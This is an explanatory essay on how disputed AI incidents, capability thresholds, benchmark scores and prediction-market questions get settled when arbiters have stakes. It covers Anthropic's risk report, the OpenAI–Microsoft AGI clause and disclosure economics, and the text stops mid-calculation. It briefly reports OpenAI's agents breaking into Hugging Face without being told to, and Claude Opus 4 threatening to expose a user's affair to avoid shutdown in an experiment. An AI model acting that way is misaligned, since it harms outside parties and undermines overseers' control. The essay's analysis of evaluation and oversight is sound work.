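# Settling disputed AI incidents, capability thresholds and benchmark results when the judges have a stake

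## What does it mean to settle a contested AI outcome, and who can do it?

Settling a contested AI outcome means giving an official answer to a disputed question of fact about an AI system. Did a company's agents break into an outside system without being told to? Has a model crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities? Is a record score genuine? Bets, contracts, company policies and laws increasingly depend on the answers. A developer may have to delay a release if its model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in its safety policy or in a contract, that triggers duties. A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out based on the answer to a question, has to decide which side to pay.

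An arbiter is the person, body, vote or program whose ruling settles the answer. Good arbiters are hard to find, because the developer usually holds the evidence and most people who could interpret it stand to gain or lose by what it shows. An arbiter with such a stake is an interested arbiter. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and METR, an outside organization, published accounts on the same day (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on records that OpenAI supplied.

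### From question to consequence

Settling a disputed outcome involves the same steps whether the arbiter is a court, a market or a company's own safety team. Someone poses a question. Someone writes down what would count as yes or no, which prediction markets call the resolution criteria, and may also name a page, dataset or body as the authority for the facts (the resolution source). Someone gathers evidence, and the arbiter weighs it and issues a ruling, or resolution. The losing side may be able to appeal. The outcome may then lead to a payout, a delay or a fine, or it may have no consequence.

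A fairly modest case from early 2026 shows how each part can go wrong, even where the final answer was probably right. Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development to a dangerous degree, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, checked the company's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found a problem with the first step, the choice of question. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers, and treated a no as grounds for calling the risk low. METR objected that AI could speed up research enormously, and dangerously, while people still chose its direction. A correct answer to Anthropic's question could therefore miss the danger.

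The criteria were also unreliable. Anthropic asked staff whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, stand in for an entry-level researcher. Five people gave answers that pointed to a higher risk. Anthropic later said that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Criteria can also change afterwards. Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in August 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the new research wording acceptable but worried that the biological one now covered only a single route to harm. He expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold. This is a forecast, but a developer can do so because it writes the criteria it must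 follow.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so the survey didn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Staff read in the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and METR suspected that this nudged them towards ruling it out.

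Anthropic acted as its own judge here and overstated the survey's findings. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it had followed up with the five dissenters by direct message, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them.

METR's review was the closest thing to an appeal, but it could not overturn the ruling. Anthropic held a general veto over the review's publication but did not use it. METR called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence from outside the company's report, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of trouble.

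Most AI disputes lack even that. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the bodies that might settle these disputes as nascent. Courts are the exception, and a judge can order a company to hand over documents, which no invited evaluator can do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

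The consequence of a decision comes last, but it affects every earlier step, because an arbiter who would bear it has a reason to prefer the answer that avoids it before any evidence arrives. Anthropic, for example, says it would have owed a more comprehensive risk report if it had lost confidence in its answer on Opus 4.6.

### Wording, facts and missing evidence

People may disagree about an outcome because they dispute what the words mean, what happened, or evidence that only one side can see. A remedy for one kind of disagreement does little for the others.

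An engineer might tell an agent to attack a practice target, and the agent might attack a real company on the way. Two people can agree on every command the agent ran and still disagree about whether the break-in was "unprompted". Further investigation won't help them, but a definition of the word written beforehand would have.

In other disputes, the terms are clear but the facts are uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and at first thought that attackers could not use them. Further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. A conclusion reached after the first look would have been honest but wrong. Time, access and more testing can resolve disputes like this one.

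Definitions and extra experts help little when outsiders cannot see the evidence. The developer has the logs, the training data and the unreleased model, and it has serious reasons to keep them private. People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI fear that published findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside the company could take what they learn to a rival. Another person with knowledge of such dealings said the information a company regards as crucial property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential material without the company's consent. An evaluator may then know the answer but be unable to show the evidence for it, so a reader who distrusts the evaluator cannot check.

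### Who might rule, and what they have riding on it

The table lists the main candidates. They include token voters, who hold a cryptocurrency and vote on how a prediction market resolves.

| Arbiter | What a ruling can win | What a ruling can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A release on schedule, customers, a higher valuation | Delay, new duties, lawsuits |
| Paid contractor | The fee and the next contract | The client |
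| Non-profit evaluator | Continued access to unreleased models, standing with donors | That access, or its credibility if it looks tame |
| Benchmark maker | Attention, as developers compete on its test | The test's value, if it admits to leaked answers or broken questions |
| Government institute | Influence and early access | The companies' cooperation, or its political backing |
| Market operator | Trading fees and a name for paying promptly | Customers on the losing side |
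| Token voters | Voting rewards, and profit on their own bets | Those bets, and the token's price if traders lose faith |
| Rival laboratory | A competitor's embarrassment | Retaliation in kind |
| AI model | No fee or wager of its own, though its maker may have both | The same |

By default, developers settle contested outcomes themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can complement. Kalkar and colleagues observe that even when outsiders take part, the companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

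The most obvious stake a judge can have is being paid by the company it judges. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two firms already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture can presumably survive losing a client, but many assessors are much smaller, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that they can come to depend financially on the companies whose products they judge.

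An evaluator that refuses payment can still have a stake, because future access can matter as much as money. METR takes no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses the companies' free credits, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation by METR's estimate, and needs access to their unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, discloses how this affected METR's conduct. METR let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting the removal of material, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the disclosure doesn't show that any finding changed. It does show that the pressure affected how the report was edited, which METR had little to gain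 by admitting. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that describes how researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure have reason to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access, even if nobody censors them.

Government institutes and rival laboratories need access too, and a rival can lose it very quickly. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and found clear weaknesses in both. Shortly afterwards Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

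A reputational stake is harder to record on a disclosure form. An evaluator who has publicly predicted a dangerous model would like to be proved right, and so would a pundit who predicted the opposite. An open bet makes that wish explicit because the arbiter has money on the question. The obvious example is a trader who votes on the outcome of a market he has bet in, but company shares can create a similar stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it.

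A judge's stake can be a belief about AI risk, with no money involved. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Someone who holds that view may read an ambiguous log as a warning, while someone who thinks the fear is overblown may read the same log as a malfunction. Anyone who has spent years in this field probably has an opinion on the matter.

### Interests that pull both ways

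Readers can't reliably correct for all this by assuming that companies play danger down and safety researchers play it up. A developer can avoid duties and delay by denying that its model has a dangerous capability, but it can also advertise that capability to persuade customers and investors that it has the strongest model. Both motives can apply to a single finding. A recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly alarmed people in the field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and the same news would presumably please a shareholder.

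Evaluators face a similar split between a pull towards gentleness, which METR's disclosures describe, and a pull towards alarm, which critics of the field allege. The critics' favourite example is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that the user planned to shut the chatbot down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called such evaluations "effectively designed to grab headlines". Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he had deliberately made the demonstration as shocking as possible to teach people what the risks look like. The two accounts are compatible. The experiment showed what a model could do once the researchers had closed off its other options, but very little about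 how often it would do so in ordinary use. Anthropic also published this unflattering result about its own product, which a simple theory of corporate self-interest would not have predicted.

### Bias and the appearance of bias

A judge can have a stake in an outcome and still rule correctly. Actual bias means that the stake changed the ruling, while the appearance of bias means only that a sensible outsider would wonder whether it had. Universities, which have long had to police research money, distinguish between the two. Under Dartmouth's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a conflict exists where outside interests might reasonably lead an independent observer to question a person's decisions, but not all conflicts are prohibited. MIT (2025) tells its researchers that neither a conflict nor the appearance of one implies wrongdoing. MIT's rules require some conflicts to be eliminated, but often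 the university and the researcher can manage a conflict instead.

The appearance of bias still matters because outsiders can rarely observe actual bias, and the person who has it may not notice. It also matters because a ruling must be both correct and acceptable to the losing side. But appearance is poor evidence of actual bias. METR needs Anthropic's goodwill and agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, which looks bad. In the same review, however, METR called the company's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could still have blocked publication.

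Excluding everyone with an interest might leave nobody who could do the work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies already. Very few people would remain after excluding shareholders, former employees, users of free credits, people with close friends at a developer (METR also discloses some of these friendships) and people with firm views on AI risk.

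*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says a blanket ban on people with past ties to a developer would likely be impractical and undesirable. It asks evaluators to disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, to avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and to accept no reward from those developers that depends on the result. By that standard, a former employee could judge a developer's model if he disclosed his past employment. The rule on rewards doesn't cover a bet with someone other than the developer, even though the bet also pays the arbiter only if the result goes one way. Such a bet would presumably count as another conflict to disclose and manage.

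## How much can be settled in advance by the wording of the question?

One way to handle judges who have a stake in the outcome is to leave them less to decide. If the criteria are precise enough, a developer's friend and its worst critic will give the same ruling, so it hardly matters which of them is the judge. This works well for some questions, but the facts that are easiest to check are seldom the ones people wanted to know, and even careful drafters leave gaps that somebody has to fill later.

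### A clean answer to a narrow question

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, asks its traders every month which company has the best AI model. Nobody could settle that question without a definition of "best", because a model can be excellent at coding and mediocre at poetry. The rules therefore use the ranking of text models on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), the December contract goes to the company whose model ranks first at noon Eastern time on 31 December, with "style control" removed. Style control is a statistical correction for things like length and formatting, which can win votes for an answer that is no better in substance. If companies tie on rank, the one with the higher unrounded score wins, and if they still tie, the one that comes first in the alphabet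 wins.

Traders with money on a tie need some answer, and an arbitrary rule known beforehand, such as alphabetical order, causes less trouble than a sensible one that somebody picks afterwards. The rules in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, a one-day version of the question, even cover a website failure. The market stays open, and the first check after the leaderboard returns decides the result. Rules like these leave an arbiter with a stake very little room to influence the result.

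The winner, though, is only the name at the top of one leaderboard at one moment. Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January?* has the same kind of question with style control switched on, so "best" can have two official answers at once. Kalshi, a rival market under US federal regulation, checks the leaderboard two hours before Polymarket, breaks ties differently and lists individual models instead of companies. In October 2026 Polymarket paid the traders who had backed Google, while all three models listed on Kalshi lost, though both markets presumably followed their own rules. Specifying the hour and the tie-break also can't make the leaderboard a sound measure of quality.

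A leaderboard position, a sum of money or a date is easy to check, but it is usually a proxy for what people care about. The closer a criterion comes to what they care about, the more judgement the arbiter has to use. A narrow criterion is fine for a small bet, but in a safety policy it can miss the danger, which was METR's objection to Anthropic's question about entry-level researchers.

Even a careful definition can leave the arbiter with a hard case. The law firm Steptoe describes a pair of markets on who would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared in the background, danced and mouthed the lyrics, without a microphone. Kalshi's rules excluded people who danced or appeared without singing or playing an instrument, so the question was whether she had sung. Kalshi decided that it couldn't tell, invoked a clause that gave it sole discretion, and settled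 at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. Polymarket ruled that she had performed and paid yes in full. Kalshi's definition had narrowed the dispute from what the word meant to what she had done, but about $57 million of trading still depended on the answer.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a much larger contract, depended on a much vaguer term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) traces the term through the companies' dealings in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and for years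 afterwards the agreement provided that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter definition of AGI describes something people care about, but it makes a poor contract term. It leaves unclear whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, and whether the system has to outperform people in a test or at work. OpenAI reserved the decision for its own non-profit board, which kept the procedure simple but let one party to the deal decide. Although the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to the investors, Microsoft still had to trust that it wouldn't declare that AGI had been reached at a time when OpenAI wanted its technology back.

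Under the next version, an undisclosed 2023 agreement that The Information reported in December 2024, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is a silly definition of intelligence, since a dull but lucrative system would meet it and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away might not. It makes more sense as a contract term, because it presumably protected Microsoft from losing its licence before the investors could expect their money. Applying it would still take judgment, because an accountant can count past profits but somebody has to decide what a system is *able* to earn, and the declaration was still OpenAI's to make.

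Under the third version, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, although Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and so would recover some of its loss.

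The panel could apparently block a declaration but not start one, so if OpenAI said nothing, the panel had nothing to verify. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published no definition, criteria or names. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "not a super useful term", and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed awarding oneself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The complaint about the panel seems fair, because without published criteria outsiders couldn't tell how much discretion the panel would have, and somebody had to choose its members.

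More usefully, the same agreement made less depend on the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the remaining link to AGI. OpenAI (2026) said its revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the clause, and it's hard to read it any other way.

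The decision passed from a board to a board with a profit test, then to OpenAI backed by a panel. In the end nobody had to make it, because the parties replaced the question with dates and a cap. Two companies can do that when they are only dividing money, but a safety policy can't substitute dates for the question, because nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous.

### When it happened and when people found out

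A question with clear terms and a clear answer can also go wrong over timing. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds more than 800,000 bitcoins and had a reputation for never selling. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. Under the rules, which appear in Struct's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by December 31, 2026?*, a contract would resolve to yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. on the date in the title. The sources for deciding this were information from the company and the public record of bitcoin transactions, along with credible reporting.

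Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. If a question asks whether Strategy had sold by 31 May, the answer could depend on whether the deadline applies to the sale or to its disclosure.

The financial firm Galaxy (2026) reports that yes shares, which would pay $1 each if the answer was yes, rose from 10 cents to about 80 on the news. One trader bought around 700,000 of them at about 76 cents, believing he had found free money. Then, at 1 p.m., Polymarket posted a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and within seconds the shares were worth less than a cent. Traders twice challenged the proposed answer of no, which sent the dispute to a vote of token holders. In that vote, 98.6% of the voting power backed no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on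 Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The contracts in the same series for 30 June and 31 December settled as yes without dispute.

Galaxy calls the note a retroactive change to the rules. Galaxy also held yes shares, as it discloses, so its opinion deserves some suspicion, but the original text supports it. The rule was about selling, and nothing in it required anyone to know about the sale by midnight. The case for no is that a market has to close at some point and can't settle on information that didn't exist when it closed. That would have been a perfectly good rule, if Polymarket had written it down before people bet. (Estimates of how much they bet vary a lot: Galaxy gives $301 million in trading volume, while Daniel Frances, writing for Coinspeaker, gives more than $80 million.)

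Polymarket's traders had met this problem before. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial community handbook, separates the deadline for the event from the deadline for the data. In a market on whether a magnitude 7 earthquake would strike before August 2025, the US Geological Survey had until 7 August to list a quake that happened in time. Markets on executive orders are stricter. If the Federal Register hasn't published an order by noon the following day, the answer is no, even if the president signed it. With a rule of either kind, traders in the Strategy market would have known whether it went by the event or by its confirmation. Galaxy wants every market to state this at the outset, and nobody to be able to change it once people have placed bets.

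The gap between an event and its confirmation matters more for AI incidents, because it can last for months and the developer largely controls it. Suppose people bet on whether any developer's agents will break into an outside company by 30 June. An agent does so in April, the developer's staff find the traces in May, and the developer publishes an account in September. If the contract goes by the date of the event, the right answer is yes, but the market will have paid out on no in July unless settlement was delayed until September. If it goes by the date of confirmation, the answer is no, and the developer has in effect decided the answer by choosing when to publish. An employee who knew in May that the developer would keep quiet until autumn could then have bet on no with some confidence.

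Safety policies can have the same problem. A rule that allows a release if no serious incident *happened* in testing differs from one that allows it if staff *know* of none by the release date. The second rule is easier to apply, but it rewards a company for not looking very hard for incidents.

Drafters can handle much of this by setting a window for the event, a later window for the evidence, and a default answer if no evidence turns up. They also need to say which date counts when an incident runs over several weeks. Waiting for evidence delays both the winners' money and the regulators' answer. A six-month evidence window will also miss an incident that a company conceals for seven months, so a "no" means only that nobody produced evidence in time.

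### What a market price forecasts

A prediction market pays out on the arbiter's ruling, so traders should base what they pay on the probability of a yes ruling. People often read the market's price as the probability of the event itself. These probabilities differ whenever the arbiter might rule incorrectly or apply the question's wording in a way that traders didn't expect.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that the event happens, a the probability of a yes ruling if it does, and b the probability of a yes ruling if it doesn't. Leaving aside fees, risk and the wait for payment, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 on yes is

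price = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose an event is 60% likely, and the arbiter rules yes 80% of the time if it happened and 10% of the time if it didn't. For a share that pays a dollar on a yes ruling, correct yes rulings contribute 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 cents, and mistaken ones contribute 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 cents. The fair price is 52 cents, even though everybody in the market agrees that the event is 60% likely. Even if the event were certain, the share would be worth only 80 cents before the ruling.

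The Strategy market followed this pattern quite closely. After the filing, hardly anyone doubted that the company had sold in May, so p was close to 1. The price of about 80 cents was then roughly the traders' estimate of a, the chance that Polymarket's process would count the sale. The note at 1 p.m. cut a from about 0.8 to almost zero, and the price fell with it, although nobody had learned anything new about bitcoin sales.

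To get the probability of the event from the price, a reader has to calculate p = (price − b) / (a − b), but no market publishes a or b. With the arbiter above, a price of 52 cents means a 60% chance. With a more accurate arbiter, who rules yes 95% of the time when the event happened and 2% of the time when it didn't, the same price means about a 54% chance.

An interested arbiter can distort the market price before ruling on anything. Suppose traders think it 60% likely that a model will cross a capability threshold, but expect the developer to admit a crossing only 40% of the time and to report a false one 2% of the time. A contract that pays $1 on a yes ruling is then worth about 25 cents. A journalist who reported this as "markets see a one in four chance of dangerous capabilities" would badly understate the traders' estimate. Late disclosure also lowers the price. If an incident is 30%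 likely, and only half of such incidents come to light before the market closes, a yes share is worth about 15 cents, even with an honest arbiter who never rules yes by mistake.

### A bet about five pictures

A private bet from 2022 shows how much two people can settle in advance with careful terms and a named judge. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought that image generators would soon master compositionality, which means putting the right attributes on the right objects in the right arrangement. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, and they bet $100. According to the blog's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed to give the best available model five prompts on 1 June 2025, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least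 three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would judge.

These terms are excellent by the standards of internet arguments. Alexander nevertheless declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had the prompts run on Google's Imagen model, with robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans, and counted three successes. He accepted the third, a robot farmer, partly because it was "wearing a little hat", and argued that the model deserved some leniency because requiring a robot had made the prompt harder. He had $100 and a public prediction at stake, which may have influenced his judgement.

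Alexander's readers objected. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his professional evaluators judge the pictures, and they accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. After Surge AI published its assessment, Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the original date.

Other people were by then betting on the bet. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would succeed "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", a frank admission that it was a question about Chen as well as about image models. The forecasting site's page shows a community forecast of 90%. Alexander puts the figure on prediction markets at 62%. In January 2024 Chen's team tested newer models, allowed two prompts out of five, and the answer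 was no. Some of the traders were abusive about it. The evaluators had to make real choices, all the same. One prompt described a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, and Surge AI explains that its staff had to decide which of them should have the hat. (They settled on the cat.)

In June 2025 Alexander ran the prompts again on ChatGPT 4o and counted five out of five. Gwern agreed that he had won, and was willing to call the ball red because of the picture's overall yellow tint. The terms, the date and the judge eventually produced a result that both camps could accept. The one bad ruling came when Alexander judged his own bet early, on altered prompts. It helped that he was willing to back down, since no one could have made him.

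The result settled less than Alexander wanted. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander is "on strong grounds" in claiming the specifics of the bet, but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality. In 2024, Surge AI had expected Alexander to win by 2025 but wondered how well five short prompts measured understanding of images. Alexander himself found that 4o still failed on a longer prompt with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper. Five prompts and a judge can settle who owes whom $100, but not whether a machine understands pictures, and the two camps went on arguing about that.

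### Forecasters who grade themselves

When a forecast has no opponent and no named judge, the forecaster usually grades it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. It graded its predictions for that year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Some individual predictions can be graded with little room for argument. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, reaching 85% by mid-2025, and the real figure was 74.5%. The overall result is more open to dispute because it depends on how the forecasters combine the predictions. If they average by category, reality moved at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method. If they count every prediction equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to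 average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought shouldn't dominate the result. That's a reasonable choice, but they made it after seeing the numbers.

The same prediction can score differently depending on what it is measured against. One of AI Futures Project's published graphs contained an error. The length of coding task that AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace that the model should have produced. A prediction's starting point can also change. The project explains that this happened to one of its predictions when a later METR study led it to lower its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up work in early 2025.

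The scenario's verbal predictions had to be read more generously. It predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. The forecasters judged this correct in spirit but doubted that many people used agents that way. The scenario also predicted no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In the later "MechaHitler" episode, xAI's chatbot Grok produced extremist posts, partly at users' prompting and partly on its own. The forecasters called this a potential counterexample but did not settle whether it counted.

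None of this looks like cheating, since the project chose an overall figure that makes its forecast look worse than the alternatives do. It also published those alternatives and linked to a spreadsheet of every prediction, so critics can redo the calculation. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, also publishes its verdicts on its own forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Readers can therefore choose between a success rate of 48%, which counts only full hits, and 57%, which counts each partial hit as half. Forecasters can also share the work of review, as the AI Futures Project did when it joined Epoch AI and the AI Digest to assess a survey of forecasts for 2025. This helps, though one of the three reviewers still had a well-known view to defend.

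When a question is too broad to measure, the forecasters themselves can decide the answer. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a regular panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI is far more exact than the one in OpenAI's charter. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if so, expected it to happen in 2050.

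Nobody is going to test a model in every office job in the economy, so the panelists vote on whether the definition has been met. This has advantages over the Microsoft contract. The definition is public, no single company has to make a declaration first, and the result can't depend on a leaderboard that has become too easy for current models. But few of the present members will be available to vote in 2099. The panelists have also made public predictions, if only as a group, and someone who expected AGI in 2050 may be slow to recognise it in 2032.

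The 80% is therefore a forecast of how a majority will vote. If a majority would recognise AGI 95% of the time when it exists, and wrongly announce it 5% of the time when it doesn't, the price formula turns 80% into about an 83% chance of AGI itself, which is a small difference. The date is less reliable, because a majority could take years to form after the first system met the definition.

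## What can be inferred when the developer holds the evidence?

Careful wording doesn't help an arbiter who can't see what happened. When a developer keeps its logs private, many outsiders infer that the logs are unfavorable, because a company with good news would have published it. Economists have proved a theorem that supports this inference, but AI developers often don't meet its conditions.

### Why silence can be bad news

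*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller does best to state the true number, since buyers assume the worst that his words allow.

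The same reasoning applies to a developer that has evidence about its model's safety. Suppose safety runs from level 1, the worst, to level 5, and outsiders think each level equally likely. Every developer can prove its level at no cost and wants the highest possible rating. If all of them kept quiet, outsiders would rate each one at the average, 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 would get a higher rating by publishing, but that would lower the average of those still silent to 2.

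| Round | Levels still silent | Outsiders' rating of silence | Levels that now publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | None |

A developer at level 3 gains nothing by publishing in the first round, when outsiders already assume that silent developers are at level 3, but it gains in the second, when they assume a lower level. By the end, only developers at level 1 stay silent, and everyone knows that silence means level 1. The rounds are just a way of doing the arithmetic. Developers who could work this out would publish at once, except those at level 1.

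*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version of this result, for a salesman who can hide his data but can't falsify it. He would show everything rather than accept an estimate below the truth, so the buyer's estimate is never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't ever be too high either. The salesman has therefore hidden nothing that matters.

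The proof requires a buyer who can detect any withholding. Milgrom points out that, in effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely do this with an AI developer. They may be able to authenticate a log the developer shows them, but they can't easily establish that it hasn't withheld others.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then presents the most favourable pieces, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one he saw. If a developer ran forty tests and describes ten, its readers should probably assume that the other thirty results were no better than the weakest of the ten.

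None of this reasoning works for claims that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can't verify this, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. If developers could announce a safety level without proof, all of them would announce a 5, and nobody could learn anything from the announcement. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard account of such "cheap talk" in 1982. In their model, a speaker whose interests are close to the listener's can still convey rough categories, such as "fairly safe" or "unsafe". The categories get rougher as their interests diverge, until the speaker conveys nothing.

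Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't verify is a warranty, which works only if they can observe failure. A car buyer can't inspect every weld but can tell when the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers should be suspicious of any seller who offers less. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any damage its agents cause. But that promise is worth no more than the developer can afford, and a victim would still have to show whose agents did the damage, which may require the developer's logs.

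### An excuse that outsiders accept

In practice, companies withhold a lot of information, and not always because they are hiding something terrible. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

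An AI developer's excuse is usually different, since it has the information but says it can't release it. The mathematics is the same. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats all such obstacles as a disclosure cost that only the company knows. Dye's model is the special case in which that cost is either zero or infinite.

Take 100 developers, 20 at each safety level, and suppose that 40% of them can't disclose for reasons unrelated to safety. That makes 8 developers at each level who have to keep quiet and 12 who are free to publish, and outsiders can't tell which are which. If everyone is silent, outsiders again rate silence at 3, so the 24 free developers at levels 4 and 5 publish. The average of the remaining 76 is about 2.5, so the 12 free developers at level 3 publish too. That leaves 64:

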